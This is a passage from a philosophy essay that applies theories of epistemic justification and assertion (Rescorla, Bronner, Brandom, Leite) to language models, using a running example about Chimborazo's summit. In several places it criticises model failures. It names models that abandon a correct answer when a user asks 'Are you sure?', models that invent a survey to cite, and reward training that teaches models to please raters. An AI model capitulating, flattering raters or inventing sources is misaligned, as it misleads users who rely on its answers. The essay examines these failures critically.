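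Alston and Smithies disagree about how much must be accessible to the believer. Alston requires that she have access to the ground of her belief, such as an experience, but not to the fact that it is a good ground. Smithies objects that a person could then know exactly what experience she was having and still be unable to tell which belief it supported, so her belief would not survive reflection. He holds that someone who has justification for a belief must also have justification for thinking that she has it. If models have beliefs, Alston's requirement is easier for them to meet, because an accessible, reliable ground could justify a model's belief even if the model had no justification for thinking the ground reliable.

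The requirement about the actual basis makes the test hard to apply by questioning. The juror who convicts because of the defendant's face may recite the evidence and answer every objection when a colleague challenges her. Her verdict survives only because she has changed its basis. A model that generates its reasons after making the claim may do something similar, so a good defence of its answer about Chimborazo shows that the reasons support the answer, but not that they led to it.

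### Defending a claim by showing something

Bronner thinks that Rescorla concedes too much to the regress. Both sides usually assume that a speaker can defend an assertion only by making another one, and Bronner's main counterexample is the smashed pocket watch. He adds cases in which what the speaker shows makes the claim likely without making it true, as when someone says that Billy has been eating the cookies and points to an empty jar and a trail of crumbs. Actions can also meet other obligations that people take on by speaking. If I promise to return your umbrella, I can keep the promise by bringing it back, without saying anything more.

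Bronner finds a further case in Rescorla's own work. The pianist Edward Steuermann met a man who had written an essay to prove that nobody can play twelve-tone music from memory. Steuermann said that he did, and the man called him a liar. Rescorla remarks that the burden now seems to lie with Steuermann, even though the accusation is ridiculous. Bronner points out that Steuermann could meet that burden by playing the music from memory.

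A language model can't play the piano, but one that works with other software can sometimes do more than produce assertions.

- **A document.** Suppose a user doubts that his lease has a break clause. A model with access to the file can display the clause for him to read. This is as good as the broken watch, because the claim was about the document. A published survey of Chimborazo is different. Displaying it establishes what the surveyors reported, and the user can still ask whether the report is true.
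- **A calculation.** A model may be able to have a program subtract the two mountains' distances and display the result. The user then has the program's output as well as the model's word for it, provided that the interface distinguishes real output from text the model has written in the same style.
- **A proof.** A proof checker is a program that reads a proof in a formal language and accepts it only if every step follows by fixed rules. Users can run the checker themselves, so they need not rely on the model that wrote the proof.

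Bronner's account does not clearly cover mathematics. He considers someone who asserts a theorem and, when challenged, only invites the challenger to think about some propositions that entail it. The speaker has avoided a second assertion, but Bronner agrees that this would be a trick, and he suggests that the invitation may contain a hidden assertion. He therefore claims a clear application only where the senses provide evidence. That probably excludes a model's written derivation, but it may include a proof checker's verdict, because anyone can see that the program accepted the file, and its acceptance makes the theorem very likely to be true.

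Bronner admits that none of this stops a relevance challenge. Someone can still ask whether the program subtracted the right numbers, or whether the formal statement means the same as the English one. An egalitarian could reply that the rule covers only assertions, so a speaker who shows something doesn't have to defend its relevance. Bronner thinks this reply would go against the spirit of the view.

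Melchior (2024) argues that people who reason by their own standards cannot establish through argument that they agree about which arguments are good, because the attempt leads to another infinite regress. They must share some standards before they start. If he is right, a relevance challenge ends when the challenger already accepts that this sort of reason supports this sort of conclusion. No model or teacher could then convince a user who thinks that subtraction has no bearing on distances.

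### The purpose of the conversation

Neither egalitarians nor foundationalists seem to have an argument that their opponents must accept. Foundationalists point out that courts need a presumption because they can't postpone a verdict for ever, but few philosophical questions are that urgent. They also say that egalitarianism leads to scepticism. This would not bother an ancient sceptic, and scepticism doesn't follow if people can be justified in beliefs they can't defend. When foundationalists call it absurd to demand a defence of "2 + 2 = 4", they assume what egalitarians deny. Egalitarians also beg the question if they reply that refusing to defend it is dogmatic, because foundationalism is the view that some such refusals are proper.

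Law has not solved this problem. In *Burden of Proof in Philosophy*, Sinnott-Armstrong (2026) examines rules that would assign the burden according to a claim's form, how strongly people believe it, or the consequences, and finds that none of them helps.

The choice between the two rules may then depend on the purpose of the conversation. If the aim is to persuade, as it is in most philosophical argument, egalitarianism is the sensible policy even for someone who thinks it is false. An argument is more likely to persuade a doubter than telling him that he has no right to his question.

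Someone who asks a chat model about a mountain usually wants information, and this changes what counts as a good defence. A speaker who aims to persuade succeeds when the other person gives in, but one who aims to inform succeeds only if the other person ends up with a true belief, and ideally with some idea of how far to trust it. A model that convinced someone of the false claim that Everest's summit is the farthest from Earth's centre would have persuaded them without informing them.

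A model still has some reason to answer bare challenges in such conversations. Aijaz and colleagues observe that tax authorities ask taxpayers for evidence of their income because taxpayers have the records and can produce them more easily than anyone else. A model that has just retrieved the survey of Chimborazo is in much the same position. Showing the page saves the user work, even if he had no particular reason to ask.

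Egalitarianism has a gap, though, because it lets a speaker withdraw a challenged claim instead of defending it, and withdrawing is often easier. A model that responds to "Are you sure?" by apologising and abandoning its answer, Chimborazo, hasn't broken the rule. But it has capitulated, meaning that it has given up a correct answer when the challenge gave no good reason to, and the user is now worse informed than before he challenged the answer. A conversation meant to inform him needs a stricter rule, under which speakers withdraw a claim only when they find they can't support it or learn of a good reason to doubt it.

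### How much a good defence is worth as evidence

If Rescorla, Alston and Audi are right, a model that meets every challenge to a claim has satisfied the rules of discussion, but this doesn't make the claim justified. The model's success may still be evidence that the claim is justified. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the model would also successfully defend unjustified claims.

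Imagine a user who can judge only whether a defence sounds convincing. Suppose a geography teacher gives convincing defences of 90% of her justified claims and 20% of her unjustified ones. By Bayes' rule, hearing a convincing defence multiplies the odds that her claim is justified by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, so a starting probability of 50% rises to about 82%. Now suppose a model gives convincing defences of 99% of its justified claims and 90% of its unjustified ones. The model is better than the teacher at defending both kinds of claim, but a convincing defence from it multiplies the odds by only 1.1, which raises the probability from 50% to about 52%. These invented figures illustrate how skill in defending unjustified claims reduces what a listener can learn from a convincing defence.

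A user who examines the reasons can do much better by looking up the two summits' heights and their distances from the Earth's centre, doing the subtraction and seeing why Chimborazo's summit is farther from the centre. He then has good reasons of his own, even if the model produced its answer by luck. A model's defence can therefore help justify the user's belief without showing that the model had a justified belief to pass on.

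On a foundationalist view, whether the model had a justification depends on where the claim came from. Bronner's example of a belief based on perception doesn't apply to a text-only model. An externalist would ask instead whether the process that produces the model's geographical claims is reliable. Checking many of its answers against surveys and atlases is a much better test of this than asking the model to argue for one of them.

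### A tireless defender and a persistent interlocutor

Models can keep giving a persistent interlocutor new reasons long after a person would have given up, but a case in Turri's *On the Regress Argument for Infinitism* shows how little this could mean. Fran sees that it is 2:05 and says that it is past 2:00. Dan asks why she thinks so, and she replies that it is past 2:04. He keeps asking, and she says that it is past 2:04:30, then past 2:04:45, then past 2:04:52.5. Each answer halves the time remaining before 2:05, so after *n* steps from 2:04 she is 60/2ⁿ seconds short of it. She never reaches 2:05 or repeats herself, and each reason entails the one before.

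Turri uses the case to show that foundationalism is compatible with an endless series of reasons, because Fran's seeing that it is 2:05 justifies everything she says. But someone who had merely guessed the time, or a language model with no access to a clock, could give the same series of reasons. Dan would hear equally good answers from all three, but only Fran's belief would be justified.

Peter Klein, the leading defender of infinitism, might seem to disagree, since he holds that a questioned claim gains credibility as the series of reasons for it grows longer. Turri replies that if length has this effect, a foundationalist can also raise the credibility of her claim by giving a long series that eventually stops. He doesn't endorse length as a standard himself, and the guesser is a good reason not to. Klein could add that the reasons must be good, but then the user has to assess their quality,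 which he can't judge from the model's ability to keep giving them. Inusah (2020), in *The Regress Challenge, Infinitism and Rational Dialectics*, treats infinitism as a theory of rational discussion and argues that it answers the dialectical regress better than its rivals do. Even if it does, a theory of how to carry on a discussion doesn't establish whether anyone in it has a justified belief.

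Motivated challenges can reveal more than bare ones. If a user keeps raising independent objections to the claim about Chimborazo, using figures that the model did not choose, a false claim has many chances to conflict with something he can check. If the claim survives these objections, that is some evidence that it is true. Repeatedly asking "Why think that's true?" creates far fewer such chances, because the model chooses every premise.

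The questioner will eventually ask why he should trust the model's recall of published figures. The model might answer that it has given the right heights for Everest, Kilimanjaro and a hundred other mountains. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, identifies the flaw in this kind of answer. To show that sense perception is reliable, one might list many perceptual beliefs, such as that there was a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, and report that nearly all were correct. But someone has to check them by looking out of the window or at a photograph. The premises don't include the conclusion that perception is reliable, but anyone who gathers them relies on that conclusion. Alston suspects that no argument for the reliability of perception can avoid this.

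The model's argument has the same flaw if both its answers and the correct heights come from its own memory. Listing a thousand mountains would not make the argument any better. The user can avoid the flaw by checking the answers against an atlas.

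## Brandom's view: asserting as taking on a public responsibility

On Rescorla's view, a speaker can lose an argument and still have a justified belief. Robert Brandom, from whom Williams took the structure of his default and challenge conception, ties justification much more closely to success in argument. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), he describes asserting as taking on a public responsibility to defend what one says, and he treats the justification of a claim as a status that other speakers grant, withdraw and restore during a conversation. Private conviction plays almost no part in this account, which seems to favour language models, since they may have no convictions. But philosophers who apply the account to language models disagree about whether a model can take on a responsibility.

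### From Sellars to *Making It Explicit*

Brandom starts from Wilfrid Sellars's *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956). Sellars argued that when we say someone knows something, we are placing her state of mind in what he called the logical space of reasons, where people justify what they say, rather than describing it. Brandom illustrates the idea with a parrot that squawks "That's red" at red things. The parrot may respond to colour as reliably as a person does, but it makes no claim, because it doesn't grasp what follows from "That's red" or what would count against it. A child who says the same words knows that the thing is coloured and isn't green.

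Chapter 3 of *Making It Explicit* describes asserting as a move in a game of giving and asking for reasons, in which every player keeps score on every other. *Pragmatism and Inferentialism* (MacFarlane 2009) describes the simplest case, in which Jill's score on Tom is a list of the claims he is committed to, with a star beside each one he is also entitled to. The basic moves are making, challenging and retracting assertions, and each can change the list or the stars.

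*Commitment* is the public status of being answerable for a claim and its consequences. *Entitlement* is the status of having a right to the claim. Two claims are *incompatible* if commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other. Someone who contradicts himself is committed to incompatible claims but can't be entitled to them.

In MacFarlane's example, Tom says that boysenberries are red. Jill adds this to his list, along with the claim that they are coloured, because she thinks anyone committed to the first claim is committed to the second. If Tom has already said that boysenberries are blue, she leaves both colours on the list and removes the star from each. If he hasn't, and she thinks a berry's being red is a good reason to call it edible, she counts him as entitled to say that boysenberries are edible. She would cancel that entitlement if he were committed to something incompatible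 with their being edible. An assertion therefore works like a mathematical function that takes the score before Tom speaks and returns the score afterwards.

Jill scores Tom using her own views about what follows from what. Another player, who thinks red berries are usually poisonous, will score him differently, and the game has no official scorer to overrule either player's score.

Brandom compares commitment and entitlement to obligation and permission. Laurier (2009), in *Making "Reasons" Explicit*, argues that the comparison cannot be right. One difference is that a person who is obliged to do something is normally permitted to do it, whereas Tom is committed to two claims about boysenberries and entitled to neither. Laurier also doubts that commitment is a normative notion. If he is right, showing that machines have no place in human norms isn't enough to show that they have no commitments.

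In Brandom's account of knowledge, entitlement plays the role of justification. For Jill to regard Tom as knowing that boysenberries are red, she must take him to be committed to the claim, take him to be entitled to it, and accept it herself. These conditions correspond to the belief, justification and truth of the traditional definition of knowledge. A player keeps or loses entitlement through exchanges with other players.

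### Three ways to vindicate a claim

Someone who makes an assertion gives her hearers permission to repeat it and use it as a premise. In return, she takes on the responsibility of showing that she is entitled to it, but only if somebody properly challenges her. She can meet such a challenge in three ways.

A challenged player can give a reason by asserting something else that supports the claim. Suppose Tom says that an apple is ripe and Jill challenges him. He replies that it's a Winesap and it's red, and Jill, who thinks that red Winesaps are ripe, restores his star. MacFarlane points out that she should do so even if Tom did not infer from the apple's colour that it was ripe and doesn't think that the colour supports his claim. The scorekeeping doesn't record a player's grounds for a claim, and players incur sanctions for being committed to something without entitlement, however that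 came about.

The basing relation therefore doesn't matter in Brandom's game. The juror who convicted because of the defendant's face would recover her entitlement by reciting the evidence. A model that composes its reasons only after a user asks for them is in no worse a position, so Brandom's test is much easier for models to pass than the one Smithies built on Alston's idea.

A speaker can also defer to whoever told her. If a stationmaster says that the last train leaves at 22:40 and a passenger repeats this to a friend, the passenger can answer a challenge by sending the friend to the stationmaster. The passenger's entitlement to the claim depends on the stationmaster's. A model defers in this way when it cites the 2016 survey of Chimborazo. The deferral works because the surveyors exist, made the claim and can answer for it. If a model invents a survey, its reply may look just as good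 in the transcript, but nobody can take over responsibility for the claim.

Users defer to models too. A student whose teacher questions the Chimborazo claim in her essay may reply that a chat model told her. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) uses Brandom's account to explain why this is risky when models overstate their claims. If a model describes an effect as large and the evidence as settled, it licenses readers to reason from both statements. They may draw a long chain of conclusions for which nobody will ever hold the model accountable.

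Finally, an observer can appeal to her own reliability. If someone says there is a boat in the harbour and is challenged, she can answer that she is looking at it and has good eyesight. A scorekeeper who already takes her to be reliable may count her as entitled without asking. A text-only model has no observations of mountains to report, but users may still find that its geographical claims are usually right. Such reliability alone can't make it a player. A barometer's reliability entitles the person who reads it to say that the pressure is falling, but nobody thinks the barometer has asserted anything.

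### What counts as a challenge

Like Williams, Brandom thinks that speakers are entitled to their claims by default and that doubts, too, sometimes need justifying. Which claims need vindicating, and when, depends on what the participants treat as needing it.

If a challenge could succeed without any entitlement of its own, a persistent challenger could take away every player's stars. Brandom's simplest model prevents this by requiring anyone who challenges a claim to assert something incompatible with it. The challenger thereby takes on a responsibility of her own, and the other player can challenge her in turn. Brandom still describes challenges in a similar way in the summary of his 2025 Pufendorf Lectures, where he says that people challenge claims rationally by giving reasons against them (Brandom 2025, *Abstracts of Lecture Series and Individual Lectures*).

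On the simplest version of Brandom's account, "Are you sure?" changes nothing, because the user who asks it has asserted nothing. If the user instead says "No, it's Everest", the language model has to defend its answer. The user's reply gives no evidence, but it is incompatible with the claim about Chimborazo and has the same default entitlement as any other assertion. The user also has to defend that reply if the model challenges it.

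Oddly, this means that the model owes a reply to a user who bluntly contradicts it but not to one who politely asks how it knows, even if the polite user has better reason to worry. The traveller's friend would owe him no answer to his question about the train until the traveller had found out about the old timetable for himself. Brandom could count some questions as challenges when the questioner has a reason for asking, but he would then need a rule to identify those questions, and the attraction of the simplest model is that it doesn't need one.

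When a speaker fails to answer a proper challenge, the claim stays on her list without a star. She remains answerable for it, but she can't use it to support other claims, and her hearers can no longer repeat it on her word. If she retracts it, scorekeepers delete it and any consequences she was committed to only because of it. They may also restore claims that it had blocked.

A model that responds to "Are you sure?" by withdrawing its claim about Chimborazo has therefore changed its own score substantially, though the question itself had not changed it. The model has also removed an obstacle to asserting that Everest's summit is the farthest. The simplest game penalizes players for holding claims without entitlement, not for abandoning claims they were entitled to, so capitulating is as safe for the speaker as it is under Rescorla's rule.

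### Scoring the Chimborazo conversation

The table shows the score the user keeps on the model if he starts out believing, as many people do, that sea level is the same distance from the Earth's centre everywhere.

| User's turn | What it does to the score | Commitments the model adds in reply | Is the model entitled to the Chimborazo claim afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks which summit is farthest from the centre | Nothing | Chimborazo's summit is the farthest | Yes, by default |
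| "Are you sure?" | Nothing | The two distances from the centre | Yes |
| "Everest is 8,849 m high and Chimborazo only 6,263 m." | Removes the entitlement | Both heights, and the equatorial bulge | No |
| "How do you know the Earth bulges?" | Nothing | The results of the expeditions and of satellite measurement | No |
| "Why does the bulge matter?" | Nothing | Sea level is about 4.7 km farther out at Chimborazo | Yes, once he follows the arithmetic |

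The two heights are correct and compatible with the claim about Chimborazo. They challenge it only on the user's assumption that the Earth is a sphere. A geographer reading the conversation would keep the star beside the model's claim throughout, because in her view the user only thinks he has challenged it.

The model's reply to the heights is also riskier than it looks, because accepting both figures commits it, in the user's eyes, to claims that are incompatible with its first answer. If it stopped there, the user would treat it as Jill treats Tom when Tom calls the same berries red and blue. Mentioning the bulge doesn't help until the user sees what it has to do with the heights, because he scores by his own view of what supports what. The last question is therefore worth answering even though it has no effect on the score, since a user who asks it has not yet restored the model's entitlement.

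On Brandom's account, whether the model is justified in its claim midway through the conversation depends on who is keeping score. The geographer can say that the user is mistaken and prove it to him by subtraction, but she does so as another participant keeping score.

### The queen's shilling and the boy who cried wolf

Brandom uses an old recruiting practice to show that a person can take on a commitment without meaning to. In eighteenth-century Britain, a man enlisted by accepting "the queen's shilling" from a recruiting officer. This let men who couldn't sign their names join, but officers also went to taverns in disguise and offered the coin to drinkers, who learned that they had enlisted when they sobered up. They were still committed, because a court martial was entitled to punish them if they left.

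If commitment works like this, a speaker can be committed to a claim without believing it. A liar is as answerable for her claim as an honest person, and so is someone who repeats a slogan without thinking. Many philosophers, however, hold that a proper assertion also requires belief. On this account, showing that nothing in language models resembles being convinced would not be enough to exclude them from the game.

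However, the example supports models less than it first seems to, because it depended on a settled custom that taking the coin counted as enlisting, and on an army that could enforce it. No such custom settles what a chat model's answer counts as. Some users hold a model to its words ("but you said it was Chimborazo"), and others treat its answers like search results. Many chat products also display a notice that the model can make mistakes. The notice is a reason for users to check the model's claims, so it withdraws some of the permission to rely on them that an ordinary assertion would give.

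The sanction can be milder than a court martial. The boy who cried wolf raised so many false alarms that the villagers ignored him when a wolf came. Brandom treats this as a penalty within the game. A player who keeps making claims without entitlement may lose the standing to make claims that others will take up. The boy has lost that standing even if he doesn't care about it.

Users can impose this penalty on a model by no longer taking its word, whether or not the model minds. But people also stop consulting a barometer that is often wrong. The villagers also blamed the boy for the false alarms and treated him as someone who should have known better. People sometimes blame a model and ask it to explain itself, and it usually apologises. Whether the apology commits anything that will still exist tomorrow is a separate problem, about who bears a model's commitments over time.

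### What Brandom has said about computers

Brandom answered a question about neural networks in a July 2018 interview, more than four years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Frápolli and Wischin (2019) published the interview as *From Conceptual Content in Big Apes and AI*. He saw no reason in principle why computers could not be "discursive creatures", his term for those who make claims and give reasons. He rejected John Searle's argument that intelligence without consciousness makes no sense, and he did not consider being made of electronics an obstacle.

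Brandom drew a sharp line between creatures that play the game of reasons and those that don't. Players must distinguish what someone is committed to from what she is entitled to, and let both statuses pass from one claim to another by inference and from one speaker to another by testimony. He thought some other primates treat some behaviour as correct and some as incorrect, but that this isn't enough. He saw no evidence that chimpanzees track commitments and entitlements in this way.

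Brandom then distinguished two things that computers might achieve. They might join human practice, using words that people have already given meaning, or a group of them might give meaning to their own messages without human help, which he thought much harder. He called computers "already second-class members of our discursive community", since people use them to extend their senses and treat them as reporters of what is going on.

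Brandom expected the greatest difficulty to come from inferences that are good until someone adds a further fact. If one mountain rises higher above sea level than another, it is reasonable to infer that it also reaches farther from the Earth's centre, but not after learning that the lower mountain stands almost on the equator. A reasoner must ignore countless possible facts of this kind, yet respond when one comes up. In 2018 he said it remained to be seen whether neural networks suited this task. Language models now manage many everyday cases, including the one about the mountains, so this obstacle is now much smaller. His requirement that players track commitments and entitlements separately still stands, and most of the recent dispute concerns what it takes to meet it.

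### The case for counting models as players

In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton treats the answer to whether models take part in linguistic practice as dependent on the framework one uses. Writers who share Brandom's framework still disagree about the answer.

The simplest argument that language models can make assertions is that players acquire commitments when others attribute them, and users often attribute commitments to models. A user who objects that an answer contradicts an earlier one is keeping score in Brandom's sense. Unlike the parrot, a chat model asked what follows from "That's red" will also say that the thing is coloured and that it isn't green all over.

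Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, argue that Brandom's theory of meaning suits language models better than rival theories do. To apply a theory that explains meaning through speakers' intentions, one must first establish whether a model has any. Brandom explains meaning through the norms for using words, so Arai and Tsugawa can stay neutral about whether models have minds. But their argument concerns what a model's output means, which doesn't establish whether the model is committed to it. The sentences in an anonymous leaflet, for example, have consequences and conflict with other sentences, but the leaflet isn't committed to them.

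Arai and Tsugawa find a place for norms in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage of training in which people rank a model's replies. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each reply a number, *r*, that fits the rankings. For each pair of replies, training reduces the quantity

−ln σ(*r*(preferred) − *r*(rejected)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

This is about 0.69 if both replies get the same reward, and about 0.13 if the preferred reply's reward is higher by 2. The developers then adjust the language model to produce replies with high rewards, while keeping it close to its earlier behaviour.

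The rankings do express human judgements about which replies are better. But each reply gets one number, however many claims it contains, and a rater may prefer a courteous reply with an error to a curt reply without one. Tom can see from Jill's score which of his claims has lost its star and which others lose theirs as a result. A reward contains no such information, so a model may learn to please raters without learning what a particular claim commits a speaker to. Developers can instead train models on feedback about individual claims. This would bring the training closer to scorekeeping, but it would not show that the model has become answerable to anyone.

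### Keeping score on others

Attribution by others is also not enough. A person playing chess against a computer may say that it wants to protect its queen, and this helps her predict its moves. In *Making It Explicit*, Brandom calls the intentionality of such systems derivative, because it depends on the people who interpret them. In *Brandom's Challenges*, Wanderer explains that Brandom starts from the idea that to be rational is to be interpretable by us, and then asks what about the structure of our own practice makes us rational. Part of the answer is that people interpret one another. A full player keeps score on others and acknowledges her own commitments, which others also attribute to her.

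The objection has to be that the model does not keep score, because it is no objection in itself that the model's words get their meaning from people. No individual speaker of English gave the language its meaning, and in the 2018 interview Brandom allowed that a computer could join human practice without being able to create meaning.

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, makes the most general form of this objection. He argues that in conversations between people and models, only people enforce correctness, bear accountability and decide whether an answer has any practical standing. More capable models would not change this, because having a commitment means occupying a position in a practice where others can challenge and sanction you, rather than having a capacity that a test could detect.

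Fenoglio is right that no test score could make anyone answerable. But his first condition depends on what people let models do. Suppose a school has a model mark its geography papers and stands by the results. A pupil who wrote "Everest" loses a point because the model marked the answer wrong. The school gave the model that power and can take it away, just as it can with human examiners. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could put an artificial system in the position he describes, so his argument shows at most that models are not in that position now.

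Fenoglio also considers experiments on whether models can report their own internal states. In one, Lindsey inserted the pattern for a known concept into a model's internal activity and looked for effects on what the model reported about itself. He found that the ability to report internal states was limited and unreliable. Fenoglio replies that monitoring one's own states is not the same as undertaking a commitment. Brandom's account supports him, because acknowledging a commitment means owning up to a claim in front of others. A person who understands herself badly can still admit that she made a claim and take it back.

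In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad examines whether a model takes on this responsibility. He reads one short answer from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, on whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends, as a small policy text. He takes his standard from Brandom: a speaker who gives reasons can lose entitlement when her claims conflict, and she is bound by how she repairs or withdraws them. A model that silently dropped a claim would fail this standard, because scorekeepers need to know whether a speaker has given up a claim or merely stopped mentioning it. But one answer from one model can show very little about models in general. Politicians also often drop claims silently, and nobody concludes that they make no assertions.

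### Following a rule and matching a pattern

Other critics doubt that anything a model does could count as responding to a reason. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) replies to Reto Gubelmann, who appealed to Brandom in discussing what gives a model's words their meaning. The paper distinguishes taking part in norms from being something that people use within them. It argues that a model that outputs "Paris is the capital of France" has made no commitment that it is prepared to defend or that anyone could hold it responsible for.

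Current models are clearly prepared to defend their claims, if that means giving reasons when asked. The point about responsibility is stronger, but it relies on the argument that commitments presuppose conscious agency and mental states. That may be true, but Brandom explicitly refuses to make consciousness a condition, so anyone who adds it needs an independent argument for it. Ryan Simonelli's *Sapience without Sentience* (2026) also works from Brandom's account, and considers whether conceptual understanding can exist without consciousness.

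Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, argues that a language model only simulates assertion, even when it gives reasons and retracts claims on request. He bases this on the distinction Brandom takes from Wittgenstein between following a rule and behaving in a way that happens to fit one, rather than on whether the model is conscious. A child learns to speak among people who treat her as answerable for what she says, whereas a model learns which words tend to follow which.

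The distinction is sound but hard to apply, because any finite stretch of behaviour, a child's or a model's, fits many different rules. Brandom looks for what else is needed in the people around the child, who treat some of what she says as correct and some as mistaken, rather than inside the child herself. Sambrotta could reply that this works only if the child comes to treat her own words and theirs as correct or mistaken too. But a model can point out a user's mistake and concede its own, and Sambrotta holds that no amount of such behaviour is enough. He then has to rely on how the model learned, although how a player came to make a claim plays no part in the scorekeeping.

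He considers several other descriptions of what models do. A model might speak for somebody else, as a spokesman does, but he objects that in most conversations no identifiable person or company takes responsibility for its words. It might make rudimentary assertions, like a child learning to talk, but he thinks that models respond to statistical norms and lack even a partial grasp of the right ones. He is more sympathetic to the proposal that users make believe that a responsible agent produced the output.

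Make-believe describes some conversations with chatbots well, but not one in which a tenant asks whether his lease has a break clause and gives notice based on the answer. He isn't pretending that the answer is a claim about his lease, because he uses it as a premise in deciding what to do and will complain if it is wrong. He may, however, be wrong about whether the model can answer the complaint.

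The philosopher Pete Wolfendale takes a middle position, which Belshaw used as the title of his post, *LLMs are "in the game, even if they're not strictly playing it"*. This position is close to Brandom's remark about second-class members and seems the best description of current models on Brandom's account. The models' claims enter other people's scores, conflict with other claims and lose authority when they go undefended. It is much less clear that the models themselves can bear the responsibility of making a claim.

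This difference affects whether someone who relies on a model can defer to it when challenged. A passenger who repeats what the stationmaster told her can leave the stationmaster to defend it. If a model can't take over responsibility in this way, the student who wrote about Chimborazo can't meet her own responsibility by naming the model, however well it would have answered her teacher's questions. She can cite the surveyors, to whom the model was deferring, or argue that the model is reliable about mountains, as she might argue that a barometer is reliable. Either way, she is still responsible for answering the teacher's next challenge.

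## Leite's view: being justified as being able to justify

Like Brandom, Adam Leite ties being justified to defending a belief. But Leite thinks it matters whether the juror convicted because of the evidence or because of the defendant's face, which Brandom's scorekeepers don't ask. On Leite's view, a defence succeeds only if the speaker offers her reasons sincerely and those reasons help to explain why she holds the belief. It is hard to design an experiment that shows whether a language model is sincere, but experiments can show a good deal about whether its stated reasons explain its answers.

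### The Spectatorial Conception

Philosophers who separate being justified from justifying, such as Alston and Audi, think that a belief is already justified or unjustified when someone challenges it. On this view, a person who defends her belief is like a spectator of her own mind, reporting a status that was fixed beforehand. Leite calls this the Spectatorial Conception. In *What the Basing Relation can Teach Us About the Theory of Justification*, he argues that its supporters need the basing relation to explain why someone who has good evidence but believes on a hunch isn't justified, but that they can't use it to do so.

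Suppose the geography teacher says that she believes the claim about Chimborazo because a certain atlas says so, and a colleague shows her that the atlas is full of errors. She now has to find a better reason or give up the belief. She would be evading the criticism if she replied that she may have misreported her reason and that her real one could be good. But if declaring a reason only reports what a belief already rests on, this reply makes sense, because the colleague may have discredited only the reason she reported, not the one her belief rests on. Leite concludes that her sincere declaration makes the atlas her reason, however she first came by the belief, and makes her responsible for defending it.

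Leite, in *Believing One's Reasons Are Good*, connects this with the fact that people can change their beliefs by weighing reasons. When they deliberate, they form commitments that they can express, defend and revise, alone or in conversation. A commitment in Leite's sense is a stand that a person has taken herself by considering reasons, unlike a commitment in Brandom's sense, which even a liar has.

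### The two-part condition

Leite's *A Localist Solution to the Regress of Epistemic Justification* describes being justified as an ability to give objectively good reasons for a belief. The believer must draw these reasons from things that she responsibly and correctly takes there to be no reason to doubt. Perrine quotes the full condition, which a belief can meet in either of two ways. It can meet it without support from further reasons if:

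- there is no reason to doubt the belief,
- the believer is in a position to end the conversation by responsibly saying so, and
- she does not currently hold the belief for a bad reason, or in an irresponsible or irrational way.

Otherwise she must be able to defend it with a reason, or a chain of reasons. She must believe the reasons she cites, they must really support the belief, and the chain must reach something that meets the three requirements above.

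Leite calls a claim that can end a defence in this way a *terminating claim*. In his example, a woman tells her spouse that her sister is unhappy with her job. When he asks why she thinks so, she replies that her mother just told her on the phone. It would be ridiculous for him to then ask why she thinks it was her mother. She has to give him a reason for the claim about her sister, but not for the claim about the phone call unless he has some reason to doubt it.

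A person may have no reason to doubt something even though there is a reason to doubt it. The friend in Williams's railway example had no reason to doubt the time he gave for the last train, but there was one, because his timetable was a year old. Leite defines a reason to doubt as a consideration whose truth counts against the belief or against the reliability of the way the believer acquired it. The friend's claim therefore could not end the conversation, though he had done nothing wrong yet. Leite wants this result because he thinks a justified belief must be objectively likely to be true, and being blameless in holding a belief doesn't guarantee that.

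According to Leite, the believer must also be responsible, meaning that she has done what others can reasonably expect of her to reach the truth, such as gathering evidence and resisting wishful thinking. Her belief must also be sensitive to the other things she knows. Young children and most animals can't meet this standard. Unlike Howard-Snyder, Leite sees no problem in this, because adults have abilities that children lack and so may also have a kind of justification that children don't. His view can probably accommodate Howard-Snyder's adult who is too shocked to speak, since she still has the ability to defend her belief even if she can't use it just then.

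### Offering something as a reason

Leite imagines a man who says his lawn has moles because it is full of holes and collapsed tunnels. When asked whether these are good reasons to think a lawn has moles, he says he has no idea. The holes are good evidence, but Leite thinks the man has not even attempted a defence, because he doesn't offer them as a reason. Anyone who sincerely gives a reason must take it to support her claim, and must be justified in doing so.

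The Stanford Encyclopedia's principle about relevance makes the same demand, and it seemed to start a second regress. Leite blocks one version of this regress with a distinction he finds in Lewis Carroll's story of Achilles and the Tortoise, between the premises of an inference and the thought that guides it. Suppose someone sees litmus paper turn red and infers that the solution is acidic. Her thought that red litmus is good evidence of acid guides her inference but is not one of its premises. If it had to be a premise, she would need a further belief that the enlarged set of premises supports the conclusion, and so on forever. She must still be justified in thinking that red litmus indicates acid, so an opponent can ask for her reasons. But she doesn't have to complete an infinite series of inferences before drawing a conclusion.

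For Leite, a person's belief isn't justified if she doesn't realise that her evidence supports it. He describes a diner whose companion tells him to finish her dessert as she leaves the table. The restaurant is noisy and he doesn't hear her, but he eats it anyway. Although he had permission, she could fairly criticise him because he didn't know he had it. Similarly, if a person's inferences happen to be reliable but she has no idea that her premises support her conclusions, then from her own point of view she is only guessing.

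These requirements make Leite's defender sincere. Unlike a player in Brandom's game, she must believe the reason she gives and take it to support her claim, and she must be prepared to give up the belief if that reason fails and she can't find a better reason.

### Reasons that do not explain the belief

Leite holds that sincerely declaring a reason can fail to make it one's own in cases of irrationality. The most important case is the rationalizer, who sincerely offers reasons that are not hers, because they play no part in explaining why she believes what she does. In *Believing One's Reasons Are Good* he adds that for reasons to be a person's own, her belief that they support her conclusion must play the right part in an ordinary psychological explanation of why she believes that conclusion.

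Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016), in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, describe a customer, Dana, who receives a $20 bill in her change instead of a $1 bill. She wants to keep it, and she tells herself that the seller is a fool, that his newspapers are sometimes wet, and that everyone keeps such mistakes. She accepts these justifications at least for the moment, so she isn't lying. But her wish to keep the money made her favour the conclusion and then lowered her standards for accepting arguments for it.

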